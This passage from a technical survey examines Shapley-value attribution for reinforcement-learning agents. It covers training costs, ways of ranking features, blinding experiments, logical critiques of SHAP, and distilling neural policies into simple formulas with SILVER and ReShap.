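To measure how the amount of training needed grows, Beechey and Şimşek used Hypercube, a grid with n dimensions and l positions along each, which gives it n features and lⁿ states. They counted the training updates (adjustments of the network's parameters) that the behaviour networks needed to reach a loss of 0.01. The count grew roughly as a power of the number of states when the number of features was fixed, but adding features made little difference when the number of states was fixed. The characteristic model needed more updates than the Shapley model, possibly because it has to learn a value for every coalition rather than one for every feature.

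Computation that grows as a power of the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of sensors. A grid of 64 states can have two features with eight values each or six features with two values each, but adding a sensor to a controller usually increases the number of states. A new sensor with ten possible readings can multiply that number by ten.

Results were more encouraging in larger versions of Mastermind, where the agent has four, five or six guesses to find a four-letter code made of As, Bs and Cs. The table shows how many updates the behaviour networks took to stop improving, averaged over ten runs.

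| Guesses | Features | States (at least) | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of states increases about 6,500-fold, but the computation needed for training barely changes. The apparent conflict with the Hypercube result may be due to different stopping criteria. The Hypercube networks had to reach a fixed loss, whereas these networks only had to stop improving, which can happen at any level of accuracy. A trained agent also probably sees only a tiny fraction of the possible boards.

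Nobody can check the accuracy in these games, since 36 features have about 69 billion coalitions. The final losses are not much help either. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, proved a bound for networks whose scores add up correctly:

$$\text{average error} \le \sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), 𝓛 is the network's loss, and 𝓛* is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have. 𝓛* is above zero whenever features have joint effects that a sum of scores cannot reproduce. In the parliament example, 𝓛* is 0.11 because the exact score of 1/3 is too high for one party alone and the sum of 2/3 is too low for two. In a large game 𝓛* is unknown, so any remaining loss may be the network's error or unavoidable. The bound takes the coalition values as given, so it does not cover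 errors in the characteristic model.

Beechey and Şimşek explain one decision from the six-guess game as a plausibility check. The agent has guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and its next guess is CCCB. The features of the second, third and fourth guesses have the highest scores, and those of the first have scores near zero. They consider this sensible because the first guess is redundant by then.

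The first guess is needed to determine the code. The clues for the last three guesses show that the code consists of three Cs and a B, and that the B is not in the first or second position. This leaves CCCB and CCBC. Only the first guess separates them, because its clues (one letter in the right position and none misplaced) place a C in the third position. The low scores could still be roughly right, because the agent may have chosen its second guess in response to those clues. In that case, the clues can be inferred from the second guess, which receives some of the attribution. But the scores could also be wrong, and we can't tell which from this example.

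### Old data and changing policies

If running the finished agent again is too costly, the networks have to train on its history, which contains states in different proportions. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble the finished agent's experience. The ideal weight for a state is its frequency under the finished policy divided by its frequency in the history. Neither is known, so Beechey and Şimşek substitute a ratio of action probabilities:

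$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t)}\left[\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\ell(s_t;\beta)\right]$$

Here π_t is the policy that chose the recorded action a_t, and ℓ is the loss for one state. In two-letter Mastermind, weighting the data reduced the error, but using fresh data from the finished agent reduced it further. In the small grid, weighting made the results worse unless Beechey and Şimşek divided the weights in each batch by their total. They used this normalization in all their off-policy experiments. Capping extreme weights, another common way to reduce noise, lowered the accuracy.

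This substitute is doubtful because the weights average 1 in every state where the old policy sometimes took each of the finished policy's actions. Suppose that in some state the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the finished policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are then 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1 because each action was equally likely to be recorded. A state that the finished agent never visits therefore keeps its full weight on average, so the weighting adds noise without correcting the proportions of states.

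Normalization changes this somewhat because it gives a larger share of the total to records whose weights vary little, which come from policies close to the finished one. In a batch of two, a record with weight 1 would get about 60% of the total on average, and a record from the old policy in the example would get about 40%. This may be why the normalized version helped.

FastSVERL can also train its networks while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek tested this with prediction explanations in two-letter Mastermind, making 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates to the explanation networks for every update to the agent. The error started low in every case, since an untrained agent's value estimates hardly depend on the features and an untrained Shapley model outputs scores near zero. With one or two updates, the error rose sharply when the agent's return began to climb. With 10 or 50, it stayed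 fairly low throughout. The explanations are thus least reliable while the policy is changing fastest, which is when a developer might most want to consult them. Preventing this takes at least several times as many updates to the explanation networks as to the agent.

### Replacing the characteristic model with one sample

In Hypercube, the characteristic model accounted for at least half of the training updates. Beechey and Şimşek therefore tested a version without it. Whenever the Shapley model's loss calls for the value of a coalition, the algorithm draws one recorded state s′ that agrees with the known features and uses the agent's action probability there:

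$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl(\pi(a \mid s') - v_s(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat{\phi}_i(s,a;\theta)\Bigr)^2$$

For the green squares, the target is now 1 or 0 at random instead of 0.5. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim et al., 2024) explains why such noisy targets can work. The network still learns the correct function if the targets are right on average, and the noise only slows training. Systematic errors in the targets, however, make it learn the wrong function. A slightly inaccurate characteristic model introduces errors of this systematic kind.

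In two-letter Mastermind, the single-sample version halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact coalition values. It converged before the standard version had finished preparing its characteristic model. For outcome explanations it saves little time, because the value function accounts for most of the computation. It also cannot replace the characteristic model in the off-policy version, whose final sum requires the action probabilities for each coalition.

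The sampling step requires recorded states that match the known features exactly. Such matches are easy to find on a game board but almost impossible to find with continuous sensors, where the only match for a velocity of 0.0213 may be the current state. Every feature would then get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi raised this objection to conditional fill-in in general.

### What remains untested

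All of these experiments used games and grids with discrete features and actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to adapt readily to continuous actions. They consider continuous states harder because even a large store of experience covers the steady-state distribution only sparsely. They suggest training another network to model that distribution, but have not done so. In a continuous task, such as controlling a car or a robot arm, a characteristic model would still produce an output by interpolating between the states it has seen. How far it interpolates would depend on the network and its training, so the problem of choosing a tolerance for "matching" states would remain but be harder to notice.

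Beechey and Şimşek also did not tune the networks or compare FastSVERL with sampling, so they did not measure when it becomes more efficient than sampling for control policies. For a policy with eight features, evaluating all 256 coalitions is probably easier than training two networks. FastSVERL makes more sense for policies with many features and many thousands of decisions to explain. Even then, repeated sampling runs show how uncertain a score is, whereas a trained network returns the same score every time, even if it is wrong. It is also unknown whether these explanations help people understand an agent better, since they did no user study.

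*BXRL* (2026) adapts outcome explanations to measures of behaviour other than the return. It states that exact calculation is feasible for up to about 20 features and mentions FastSVERL as a way to handle more, with some approximation error. Outside reinforcement learning, *OperatorSHAP* (2026) builds on FastSHAP and describes variants that replace the standard explainer network with a generalized additive model or a vision transformer.

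The most relevant test is by Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*. One of their baselines was a separate network trained on masked inputs to imitate an agent's value estimates, much like the characteristic model for predictions, though they did not run FastSVERL itself. They calculated the scores from all coalitions, so any error came from the coalition values. Even with only 9 features for tic-tac-toe and 16 for a small Minesweeper board, the rank correlation with the exact scores, where 1 means the same order, was 0.63 for tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, 0.49 against a strong one and 0.66 for Minesweeper. Part of the disagreement may arise because the network trained on states visited by a slightly random agent, while the exact scores used the states of an optimal one.

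Farhadyar and colleagues did better, with correlations of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80, using a single network that forms a belief about the hidden features and also chooses the agent's actions. It can also estimate how much each feature contributes to the agent's uncertainty about the return, which the three SVERL explanations do not cover. But the network has to be the agent, so this approach cannot explain a controller already in use.

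## From single decisions to a ranking of features

A SHAP value applies to one decision, so a thousand-step episode for a robot with 17 sensors and six motors produces 102,000 of them. Engineers usually want one number per feature, called the *feature importance*, so that they can rank the sensors and decide which to maintain, duplicate or leave out. There are several ways to calculate it, and they can rank the same sensors differently.

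### Averaging the size of the scores

The usual formula ignores the signs of a feature's scores and averages their sizes:

$$\text{FI}_{j,a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi^{(n)}_{j,a}\bigr|$$

Here j is the feature, a is one output of the policy (such as the torque on one joint), and N is the number of explained decisions. If velocity adds 0.6 to the car's push in half the steps and subtracts 0.6 in the other half, its importance is 0.6.

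A policy with several motors gives each feature a separate importance for each motor, and these can differ widely. In the swimming robot that Engelhardt and colleagues studied, the sideways velocity of the front tip had the largest influence on one rotor and almost none on the other. They combine the A outputs by dividing each importance by the standard deviation σ of that output and taking the average:

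$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{\text{FI}_{j,a_i}}{\sigma(a_i)}$$

Suppose a feature typically changes a weak motor's output by 0.2 and a strong one's by 1, and the outputs have standard deviations of 0.4 and 10. The plain average of 0.6 comes mostly from the strong motor, although a change of 1 is small for that motor. Dividing each change by its motor's standard deviation gives 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. But the formula treats all motors as equally important, so a small influence on a motor that barely moves can count as much as a large influence on the motor that produces most of the movement.

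Averaging over decisions also favours features that matter a little all the time. An obstacle sensor that changes the push by 0.9 in 20 of 1,000 steps, and has no effect in the rest, gets an importance of 0.018. A sensor that changes the push by 0.05 in every step ranks above it.

### Why signed averages are zero

Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional fill-in, a feature's average signed score for any given action is exactly zero if each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. This holds for every feature and every policy, so the signed averages contain no information for ranking features.

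The vehicle that follows road signs is an example of this cancellation. The arrow's score for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, where the vehicle turns left. The vehicle visits both junctions equally often, so the average score is zero, even though the arrow affects its behaviour at both.

Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to the efficiency axiom. The scores in each state add up to the difference between the action's probability there and its average probability, and these differences cancel over all states. On its own, this argument shows only that the averages of all the features add up to zero. To see why each one is zero, take any coalition C. Its value in state s is the average action probability over the states that agree with s on the known features. Averaging these values over all visited states gives the overall average, whichever features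 C contains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[v_s(C)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\pi(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

Adding a feature to a coalition therefore changes nothing on average.

With marginal fill-in, a feature's signed average SHAP value is also zero if the explained states and the background data have the same distribution. The average value of C is then the policy's average output when the features in C come from one random state and the rest from another. Swapping the two states shows that C and its complement have the same average value. So whatever a feature adds to C on average, it subtracts from the coalition of all the other features outside C. The Shapley formula gives these two changes equal weight, so they cancel. A signed average clearly different from zero is therefore a warning that the background data do not match the states being explained.

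The same cancellation occurs for predictions of the return but not for the return the agent obtains. In the road-sign example, the arrow's outcome scores are 0 and 2.5, which average 1.25. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether such an average is useful.

### One controller at three levels of detail

The mean absolute value doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, so researchers often show it with the individual scores. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policy that runs the compressors supplying a tool factory with compressed air. The policy receives the system pressure, a forecast of air demand in five-second steps and the current level of each compressor, and outputs a setpoint for each compressor. On a representative day of factory data, the policy used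 about 4% less energy than the installed controller. The paper explains four versions of the policy, with one or three compressors and forecasts of one to five steps.

Pressure had the highest global importance in every version, usually followed by the first forecast value. With one compressor, the importance of pressure was 0.374, where 1 is the highest setpoint. This figure is an average of absolute values, so pressure changes the setpoint by that much on average, upwards in some states and downwards in others. Bezold and colleagues instead interpret it as pressure raising the setpoint by 0.374.

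The next level, called pattern-level attribution, shows the direction of each feature's effect. It plots the feature's score against its value, with one point per decision. Low pressure had positive scores and high pressure had negative ones, and the relationship was almost linear. Forecasts of high demand raised the output, and forecasts of low demand lowered it. The scores for the compressor levels were smaller and noisier, with a weak peak at about 40% load.

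Finally, they explained nine cases, one for each combination of minimum, normal or maximum pressure with a forecast of no, medium or full demand. The pressure reading strongly raised the output at minimum pressure and strongly lowered it at maximum pressure. A faulty controller that did the opposite could have the same feature importances, so the ranking alone would not reveal the fault.

Bezold and colleagues compared the SHAP ranking with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a very small change in each input. The two rankings mostly agreed, but with three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value and the gradients reversed that order. SHAP compares the current reading with the whole range of background values, so the two methods can disagree whenever the output does not change linearly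 with the input.

The compressor levels in general may have scored low partly because Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of all the setpoints. If a reading lowers one compressor's setpoint by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.3, its score for the sum is zero, even though it determines which compressor does the work. Engelhardt and colleagues' formula avoids this cancellation by taking absolute values for each output before averaging. Bezold and colleagues warn that a low SHAP value does not necessarily mean that a compressor level is unimportant, and they suggest studying these inputs under different switching costs.

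They also computed attributions for an agent trained for only five rounds. The level of compressor 1 now ranked first, ahead of pressure, and they call this an incorrect identification. They conclude that attributions are only meaningful once an agent has learned a plausible strategy. A simpler interpretation is that the barely trained network responded most to that input. The ranking would then correctly describe a bad policy, and would be a warning sign for a developer who expects pressure to come first.

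### Hiding one sensor at a time

All these rankings concern the agent's actions. Engelhardt and colleagues used the six simulated tasks from their background-data experiment to test whether the rankings also indicate how much the agent needs each sensor to perform well.

For each task, they computed feature importances from 1,000 states, with 1,000 rows of background data. They then "blinded" the agent to each feature in turn by replacing the feature's reading with its average at every step, and measured the average return over 100 episodes. If the importances reflect how much each feature matters to performance, hiding more important features should give lower returns, so the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

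| Task | Features | Average return with all features | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 279 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker | 17 | 4,470 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.557 | 31% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

The last column is the share of the variation in return that a linear fit on importance explains. The ranking is a good guide to which sensors the agent needs for the swimmer and the lander, but a weak one for the walker, the ant and the half-cheetah, where many features with low importance caused larger losses in return than features ranked above them.

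Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of episodes in which hiding a low-ranked feature caused a large loss. In each, the robot fell over or the episode ended early because a reading left its permitted range. Such a feature may change the torques only slightly in most steps but still be essential for keeping the robot upright.

The hopper, a one-legged robot, is the extreme case. Hiding any one feature made its return collapse to almost the same low level. The results differed so little that no ranking of the features could have predicted them well.

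To find out whether the task or this particular agent was the reason, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new hopper agents, each with one feature set to zero in both training and testing. Most of these agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, except those without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity. None matched the agent with all its sensors. Most of the hopper's sensors are therefore useful but not essential for the task, and the original agent failed without them because it had learned to depend on them. The importances from the original agent did not predict the returns of the new ones either (the correlation was 0.21). Engelhardt and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect them to, since the new agents have different policies.

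An average return can also conceal what happens in individual episodes. When the angle of the swimmer's front tip was hidden, episodes went either very well or very badly, and few had a return near the average. To move forward, the swimmer has to turn its rear rotor to the side opposite the tip. Without the angle, it still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero when the tip is at either extreme, so the swimmer has to guess the side. If it guesses wrong, it comes to a standstill.

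### Removing features from the bottom of the list

Engelhardt and colleagues found that using a ranking to drop the least important sensors often fails. Hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone had made little difference. Redundant sensors can have this effect. For example, a robot that can work out its speed from either of two readings can do without one of them but not both. An engineer would therefore have to remove one sensor at a time, testing the agent and recomputing the importances after each removal.

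Even a feature with an importance of exactly zero can affect the output when the features depend on one another. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function of two features whose possible values lie on a ring. With marginal fill-in, the first feature has a SHAP value of zero everywhere on the ring, although the function depends on it. They did this by choosing outputs for the impossible combinations off the ring that cancelled the feature's effect.

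They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores. This breaks the links between the features, so the average also covers the artificial combinations. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations, the function does not depend on that feature. With shuffled data, a small average also guarantees that removing the feature changes the output only slightly. This holds for KernelSHAP regardless of how accurately it approximates the true Shapley values.

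For a control policy, the guarantee applies only to features with a small average importance. The shuffled data contain states that the agent never encounters, so a feature could get a high importance solely because of how the network responds to those states. The method is therefore better for finding sensors to discard than for ranking the rest. Even for small averages, the guarantee covers the output across the shuffled combinations, not the return. In the hopper, the return can fall sharply even when the hidden feature has a low importance.

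### What blinding mixes together

Blinding differs from SHAP in several ways, so the weak correlations do not show that the SHAP rankings are wrong about the agents' actions.

The blinded agent lacks information and also receives false information. If a hopper's knee sensor always shows the average angle, it may indicate that the leg is half bent when it is straight. Together with the correct readings from the other joints, this can describe an impossible posture. The new hoppers in the retraining test also received a constant in place of a sensor, but they had learned to ignore it, and most did far better than the unprepared agent.

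Blinding also lasts for the whole episode, while a SHAP value concerns one decision. A small error in the torque can tip the robot slightly into a state it seldom encountered in training, where its next action may be worse. Such errors matter more for a hopper, which can fall over and has no way to recover, than for a swimmer, which cannot fall.

Blinding also differs from SHAP in that it removes a feature only from the full set, not from every coalition. As in the "1 OR 1" example, hiding one of two redundant sensors may cause no loss, even if both have high SHAP importance. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP's handling of interactions between features and the risk of sudden failure in some tasks may explain some of the surprising results. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it changes the quantity measured, how long a feature is hidden and the set of coalitions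 all at once.

### Ranking features by their effect on the return

A ranking that is supposed to predict the loss of return can be based on the return from the start. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues define such a measure, global SVERL-P (the P stands for performance). Outcome explanations usually hide features only in the state being explained. The global version hides them in every state:

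$$v_{\text{global}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The policy π_C chooses actions using only the features in C, with the averaged probabilities of the behaviour explanation. The importance of feature i is its Shapley value for this game, averaged over the states the original agent visits:

$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^{\pi}}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{\text{global}}, s)\bigr]$$

Beechey and colleagues use driving to explain why both versions are useful. An ambulance matters a great deal at the moment the car has to pull over, but road markings may matter more overall because the car needs them almost everywhere.

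They calculated the global values for Gridworld-B, the small grid in which the agent goes east from its first square and then north to the goal. The x-coordinate gets 1.43 and the y-coordinate 0.64. The x-coordinate ranks higher because it alone is enough to identify the first square. The values are in points of return and add up to 2.07, the average return the agent would lose if it had neither coordinate. Global values keep their signs, so a negative value would mean that a feature lowers the return on average.

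This measure avoids two of the problems with blinding. It covers all coalitions, so redundant sensors share the credit, and the agent acts on incomplete readings instead of false ones. However, an agent with incomplete readings may reach states that the original agent never visited, where there may be no matching experience to average over. π_C also has no memory. A car without a velocity sensor could estimate its velocity from two successive positions, but π_C uses only the current position, so the measure may exaggerate how much the car needs the sensor.

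The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because each coalition needs its own episodes. At 100 episodes per coalition, eight features require 25,600 episodes, compared with 800 for hiding one feature at a time. The ant's 27 features would require about 13 billion. Because the Shapley value is linear, one can average the returns over the starting states and then calculate the scores once, but this does not reduce the number of coalitions. Engelhardt and colleagues considered using the episode return as the characteristic function but left it to future work because of the computation required.

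### Can irrelevant features rank first?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, raises a more fundamental criticism, arguing that even exact Shapley values can contradict a logical analysis of which features matter. In that analysis, a set of features explains an output if fixing their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller part of the set would do so. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set.

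Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four true-or-false inputs that could describe an alarm. The alarm sounds if its mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. In the example, the switch is off and no sensor has tripped, so the alarm is silent. The sensor readings guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant to this output. Yet it has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each sensor gets −0.12.

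The calculation treats all 16 combinations of inputs as equally likely. The alarm sounds in 3 of them, all among the 8 with the mute switch off. Learning that the switch is off therefore doubles the probability of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8, so the switch gets a positive score. The features are independent in this example, so marginal and conditional fill-in agree, and the result cannot be due to impossible states or sampling error.

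Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four true-or-false inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 input combinations. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one combination. Across all individual decisions, about 10% had a misranking, and 0.16% had an irrelevant feature in first place. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that for every larger number of inputs, some functions also produce misrankings.

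One reply is that the logical analysis identifies what guarantees the present output, while SHAP explains how that output differs from its average. The mute switch doesn't explain why the alarm is silent now, but it does affect how likely an alarm is in general. The nullity axiom still holds, because it requires a score of zero only for features that never affect the output. This reply defends the mathematics, but it doesn't justify an engineer in taking the highest score to mean "this reading caused the action".

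Critics of the argument could also object that the examples are hand-picked or that they treat class labels as numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) tries to answer both objections. The second matters little for continuous actions, since an example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has a numerical output. It could describe a controller with an override switch. The output is 1 whenever the override is on. Otherwise, it is 1.5 if a second input is on and −0.5 if that input is off. When both are on, the override alone guarantees the output of 1, but its SHAP value is zero, and the second input gets 0.25. Learning that the override is on raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second input is unknown, but lowers it by 0.25 if the second input is already known to be on, so the two contributions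 cancel.

Averaging over many decisions reduces this problem. Over the four equally likely combinations, the override's scores are 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which gives it an importance of 0.25. The second input has an importance of 0.5. The theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues implies that, when features are independent, a feature that affects the output in at least one possible state cannot have an importance of zero. The ranking may still differ from the one a logical analysis would suggest, and averaging does not improve the explanation of a single decision.

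The critics still use Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the characteristic function and propose one based on the logical definition of an explanation. In the simplest game of this kind, a coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. The override then scores 1 and the second input scores 0. In the alarm example, each sensor scores 1/3 and the mute switch scores 0.

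*Shapley Revisited* (2025) agrees that a different game can remove the theoretical drawbacks, but points out that computation is difficult. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A score that always gives irrelevant features zero must be at least as hard to compute. For continuous actions, someone also has to decide how much the output must differ to count as changed, and Létoffé and colleagues include a tolerance for this purpose. If the tolerance is zero, almost every sensor of a neural-network policy is likely to be relevant, because such networks tend to respond at least slightly to every input. A larger tolerance makes fewer sensors relevant, and the engineer's choice of tolerance helps determine which ones.

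## Using attributions to build simpler policies and guide training

Ranking sensors does not make a policy easier to read, so some researchers use Shapley values to build a simpler policy that people can check or to steer an agent while it learns. Measuring the return can test both uses, but a good return does not show that the Shapley values produced it, because a simpler method without them might do equally well.

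### SILVER: from Shapley vectors to a formula

SILVER (Shapley value-based Interpretable Policy Via Explanation Regression) turns a trained neural-network policy into a linear formula. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, tested it on Cart Pole and on a version of the mountain car that can only accelerate left or right. The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record the states it visits.
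2. Compute a behaviour explanation for each state, with conditional fill-in. The scores form the state's *Shapley vector*, such as (0.5, 0.3) for the car.
3. Sort the Shapley vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means clustering.
4. Find vectors that are about equally far from two cluster centres, and look up the states they came from.
5. Fit a linear regression to those states.

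With cluster centres μ₁ and μ₂, step 4 looks for the vector X that minimizes

$$\bigl|\,\lVert X-\mu_1\rVert^2-\lVert X-\mu_2\rVert^2\,\bigr|$$

The paper omits the absolute value, but without it the search would favour vectors deep inside one cluster. The idea is that the policy is undecided in these states, so they mark the border between the regions where it pushes left and where it pushes right.

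For a mountain-car agent trained with deep Q-learning (DQN), the result was

$$f = 0.013\,\text{position} - \text{velocity} + 0.0033$$

The simplified policy pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, it switches at a velocity of about −0.003. It therefore pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which is a sensible way to build up speed.

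Li and colleagues also applied SILVER to agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization) and A2C (advantage actor-critic), two algorithms that train a separate policy network. They compared each formula with its original network over 10 episodes. In Cart Pole, every formula got the maximum return of 500. In the mountain car, the formulas for PPO and A2C did better than their networks, and the one for DQN did slightly worse. The formulas' returns also varied less, with a 23% reduction in variance according to the project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*.

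Two of the mountain-car formulas cannot be right in the environment's usual units. The PPO formula is f = 0.35 position − velocity − 0.3. Position never exceeds 0.6 and velocity never falls below −0.07, so f is at most −0.02 and the car always pushes right. The A2C formula has the same problem. A car that only pushes right cannot climb the hill, so these formulas probably apply to rescaled sensor readings. Nobody can check them against the physics without knowing the scale. The project page presents the PPO formula as an example of an equation that people can validate.

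### Do the Shapley values help to find the boundary?

SILVER uses Shapley values only to choose the states for the regression. There are good reasons to doubt that they help.

Suppose the car's actions have the codes 0 for left and 1 for right, and the agent chooses each half of the time. By the efficiency axiom, a state's scores add up to 0.5 if the agent pushes right and to −0.5 if it pushes left. The sum therefore reveals the action, but the action was already known, since computing the scores required running the policy. Li and colleagues use this sum to prove that a boundary between the actions exists. (The threshold they give, the average action plus half the gap between the actions, would be 1 here, which is above both sums. The midpoint is zero.)

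A Shapley vector also doesn't show how close a state is to the point where the policy switches actions. Suppose a policy pushes the car in the direction it is moving, and position and velocity are independent. Position then has a Shapley value of zero in every state, while velocity has a value of 0.5 whenever the car moves right. A car barely moving right and a car moving right at top speed have the same Shapley vector, although only the first is close to the switch. If the features are correlated, the vectors spread out, but the spread reflects the correlation and doesn't necessarily indicate distance from the switch.

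If the policy outputs probabilities, the scores do change near the switch. But then one can find undecided states directly, by checking where both actions have a probability of about 0.5.

Li and colleagues did not compare SILVER with a formula fitted directly to the agent's states and actions. This comparison matters because imitating a policy with a simpler model is an idea older than SILVER. VIPER, a 2018 method they cite, trains decision trees to imitate neural-network policies without Shapley values.

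### More actions and features without names

With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters at once, so its position no longer indicates which action it represents. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, solve this by labeling each boundary state with the action the original policy takes there. They still use Shapley vectors to select the boundary states. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which gives a probability for each action.

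The method was tested on two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. It selects one boundary state for every pair of actions, which makes 36 states for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner. The simplified policies therefore learned from very few examples, although the agents had played 1,000 episodes.

These agents see images, which a neural network first condenses into 16 numbers. The Shapley values divide the credit among those numbers, but nobody knows what the numbers represent. Feature 12 was among the most important for the PPO agent in MsPacman, but we cannot tell from this whether the agent was reacting to a ghost or a piece of fruit. The numbering is also arbitrary, so we learn nothing about the game from the fact that high-numbered features mattered more in MsPacman. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack clear meanings and hope to use vision-language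 models to supply them.

The scores also don't match the paper's definitions, under which they explain either the number of the chosen action or its probability. MsPacman's actions are numbered 0 to 8, so revealing one feature can change the average action number by at most 8. (Averaging action numbers would be meaningless here anyway.) But the Shapley vectors listed for the DQN agent include scores as high as 362, so they must describe some other output.

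Qian and colleagues measured *fidelity*, the percentage of states in which the simplified policy and the original choose the same action. High fidelity often did not coincide with high return. In MsPacman, the logistic regression for PPO had a fidelity of 82.9% but a poor return. In RoadRunner, the decision tree for DQN slightly outperformed the original agent with a fidelity of only 54.7%. Some of the differences may have been harmless, since two actions can have the same effect at a given moment. But a tree that chooses a different action from the agent in almost half of all states is a poor explanation of the agent, even if it plays well.

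### ReShap drops the Shapley step

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits the simplified policy to every state the agent visits and the action it takes there, and no longer looks for boundary states. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features the original policy uses, so they don't affect the simplified policy.

ReShap's results therefore show what plain imitation can achieve. The table gives the return of each simplified policy as a percentage of the original agent's return.

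| Task and original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

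The table omits A2C for the two Atari games because those agents took the same action in every state, which any model can imitate perfectly. Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds the result, even though the numbers are only labels.

The percentages for the lander need some caution because a crash gives a negative return, and because any difference looks larger as a percentage when the original agent is weaker. The logistic regression for DQN agreed with the agent it was imitating in 73.0% of states but got almost twice the agent's return, so it was clearly doing something different. The decision tree agreed more often, in 78.0% of states, but got less than half of the agent's return.

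A comparison on Cart Pole comes closest to testing SILVER's Shapley step. Qian and colleagues fitted one set of linear formulas with SILVER and another to all of the agent's states and actions, then ran each set for 100 episodes. The two sets performed about equally well for DQN, PPO and A2C, so selecting states by their Shapley values brought no clear benefit on this task. Cart Pole is too easy to show whether SILVER's selection would help on harder problems or discard useful examples.

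The lander is a better demonstration of readable policies because its eight features are named physical quantities. One path through the PPO agent's tree fires the main engine when the craft is descending faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. An engineer can follow this rule, but the printed trees stop after three levels. The returns in the table belong to the full trees, so they don't measure how well the printed versions perform.

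SHAP ranks vertical velocity as the most important feature for all three lander agents. But in the linear formula that imitates the DQN agent, vertical velocity has a coefficient of only −0.03, compared with −1.19 for altitude. Attributions for the original policy do not necessarily apply to its imitation, especially when the imitation is this poor.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out which action the MsPacman tree would take in four situations. The participants seem to have worked with the older tree from the 2025 paper, because the questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which match that tree. The path traced in the ReShap paper uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less. Correct answers would show that the tree's rules are clear, but not that they match the agent's reasons.

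### Attributions inside the learning rule

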